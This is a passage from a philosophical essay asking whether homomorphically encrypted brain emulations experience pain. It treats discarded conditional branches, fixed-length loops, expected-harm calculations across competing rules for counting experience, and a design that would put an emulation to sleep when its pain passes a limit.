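Conditional steps in a program create a different problem for an encrypted machine. Suppose the simulated woman takes the bus to work if it is raining and walks if it isn't. An ordinary computer checks the weather and runs only one journey. The encrypted machine has the weather only as a ciphertext, so it can't determine which journey to run.

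According to *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (2024), the encryption is secure partly because the machine cannot act on the result of comparing a ciphertext with known values. If it could, an attacker could find the hidden number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

The usual solution is to run both options and select one afterwards. Malik and Kulkarni, in *COIL*, give the formula for the selection as

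bX + (1 − b)Y,

where b is the encrypted condition and X and Y are the two results. If it is raining, b is 1, so the formula gives X, the woman's state after the bus ride. The machine has also computed Y, her state after the walk, but multiplies it by an encrypted 0. The walk has no effect on anything that happens later.

Whether the walk contained any experience depends first on its size. In discussing partly duplicated circuits, Bostrom held that an added, insulated segment produces its own experience if it is large enough to have done so by itself, which suggests a test. A choice inside one simulated neuron, such as whether to fire, discards too few operations to pass. A brain simulation that works neuron by neuron might never discard anything larger. But an hour of walking involves the whole brain, so it would pass.

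The discarded option also has to make sense. *A General Purpose Transpiler for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2021) explains that an encrypted program must replace loops of variable length with loops that run a fixed number of times. Suppose the woman finds her glasses after four minutes, but the loop is fixed at thirty. The machine computes another 26 minutes of searching after she has found them. Depending on how the programmers wrote the loop, those minutes might describe a confused person, an idle one, or no brain at all.

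The discarded walk doesn't have this problem. The woman sets out in a state she was actually in, and if her shoes hurt, the pain makes her slow down and think about taking them off. She loses all of this when the machine makes its selection, but the man in the undone run also lost his hour of pain, so anyone who thinks his pain occurred should think hers did too.

Someone who counts distinct computations can ignore the repeated breakfasts but not the walk. The walk is a different experience from the bus ride, so it adds to the total even under Unification, unless the same walk has happened elsewhere. The encrypted run's entry of 1 in the first three rows of the table is therefore too low for a program with large choices like this one.

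The size of the underestimate depends on when the machine makes its selections. Suppose the woman makes ten choices, one at the start of each hour, and each leads to one of two different hours. If the machine selects after every hour, it computes 20 hours of life and discards 10. If it selects only at the end, it has to compute every path, for a total of 2,046 hours (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024). Malik and Kulkarni warn that running every path can increase computing time exponentially in the worst case.

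Their compiler, COIL, reduces the waste by finding combinations of choices that can't occur together. In one of their examples, it eliminates two of the four paths. The compiled program still has to run every path that remains possible.

### Deciding without knowing which rule is right

Someone who can't choose between the rules can still compare ways of running the day. Suppose the woman has a migraine from seven to eight in the morning, and the operators can either save eight states or use Bennett's 1989 method to save four. The probabilities below are only illustrative, and the forward passes come from the earlier table.

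| Rule | Probability | Hours of migraine, eight saved states | Hours of migraine, four saved states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct computations | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward passes | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| Every pass | 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Irreversible records | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With eight saved states, the expected amount is

0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.1 hours.

With four, it is

0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.5 hours.

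Buying more memory would therefore prevent an expected 2.4 hours of migraine. None of the four rules favours the cheaper method, so the operators have a reason to buy the memory unless they are certain that repetition adds no experience or that the machine hosts none.

Adding the rule about physical operations makes the calculation much less reliable. Suppose someone gives that rule a probability of 1 per cent and is otherwise sure that encryption makes no difference. If a plain hour of pain counts as 1 under both rules, an encrypted hour has an expected value of 0.99 + 0.01 × 12,000, or about 121. But if an encrypted hour counts as 1 under both rules, a plain hour has an expected value of about 0.99. With the same beliefs, encryption makes the pain either 121 times as bad or only 1 per cent worse, depending on which hour is used as the unit.

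The two rules have no common unit, so it isn't clear which hour should count as 1. Rules about passes avoid most of this problem because they give the same result for a single plain run and differ only in how many times the same experience occurs.

### Pain that nobody outside can inspect

The company in jessicata's example encrypted its emulated workers in the hope of getting their work without anyone experiencing it. To treat the work as harmless because it is encrypted, the company would have to be almost certain that Kosoy's view or a similar one is right. If there is a substantial chance that the workers feel as much as they would unencrypted, encryption does little to reduce the expected harm and mainly prevents the operators from finding out about any harm that occurs.

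The rules for counting experience can't be used to work out whether the total is good or bad, because the operators can't tell how good or bad any experience in an encrypted run is. The best time to check is before encryption, when someone can still examine the starting state and the simulated surroundings. After that, only a key holder can look, which is a strong reason not to destroy the key while the machine is running.

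A key holder who decrypts the final state also can't be sure what else the operator did. *A General Purpose Transpiler for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* notes that this kind of encryption doesn't verify which function the server computed. An operator could run the same painful day a thousand times and return one result. Under Unification the extra runs would do no harm, but under Duplication all the runs together would contain a thousand days of pain that neither the key holder nor the operator knew about.

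The programmers can build in some protection that works without anyone looking. They could have the program compute an encrypted bit b, which is 1 whenever the woman's pain passes a chosen limit. Before each simulated minute, the machine would compute

bS + (1 − b)C,

where C is her current state and S is the same state altered so that she is in dreamless sleep. It would then run the minute from whichever state the formula selects. The order matters, because if the machine ran both minutes first and selected afterwards, it would still compute the painful one. With the selection first, she would sleep through the minute while the machine went on adding and multiplying as before, and nobody without the key could tell that she was asleep.
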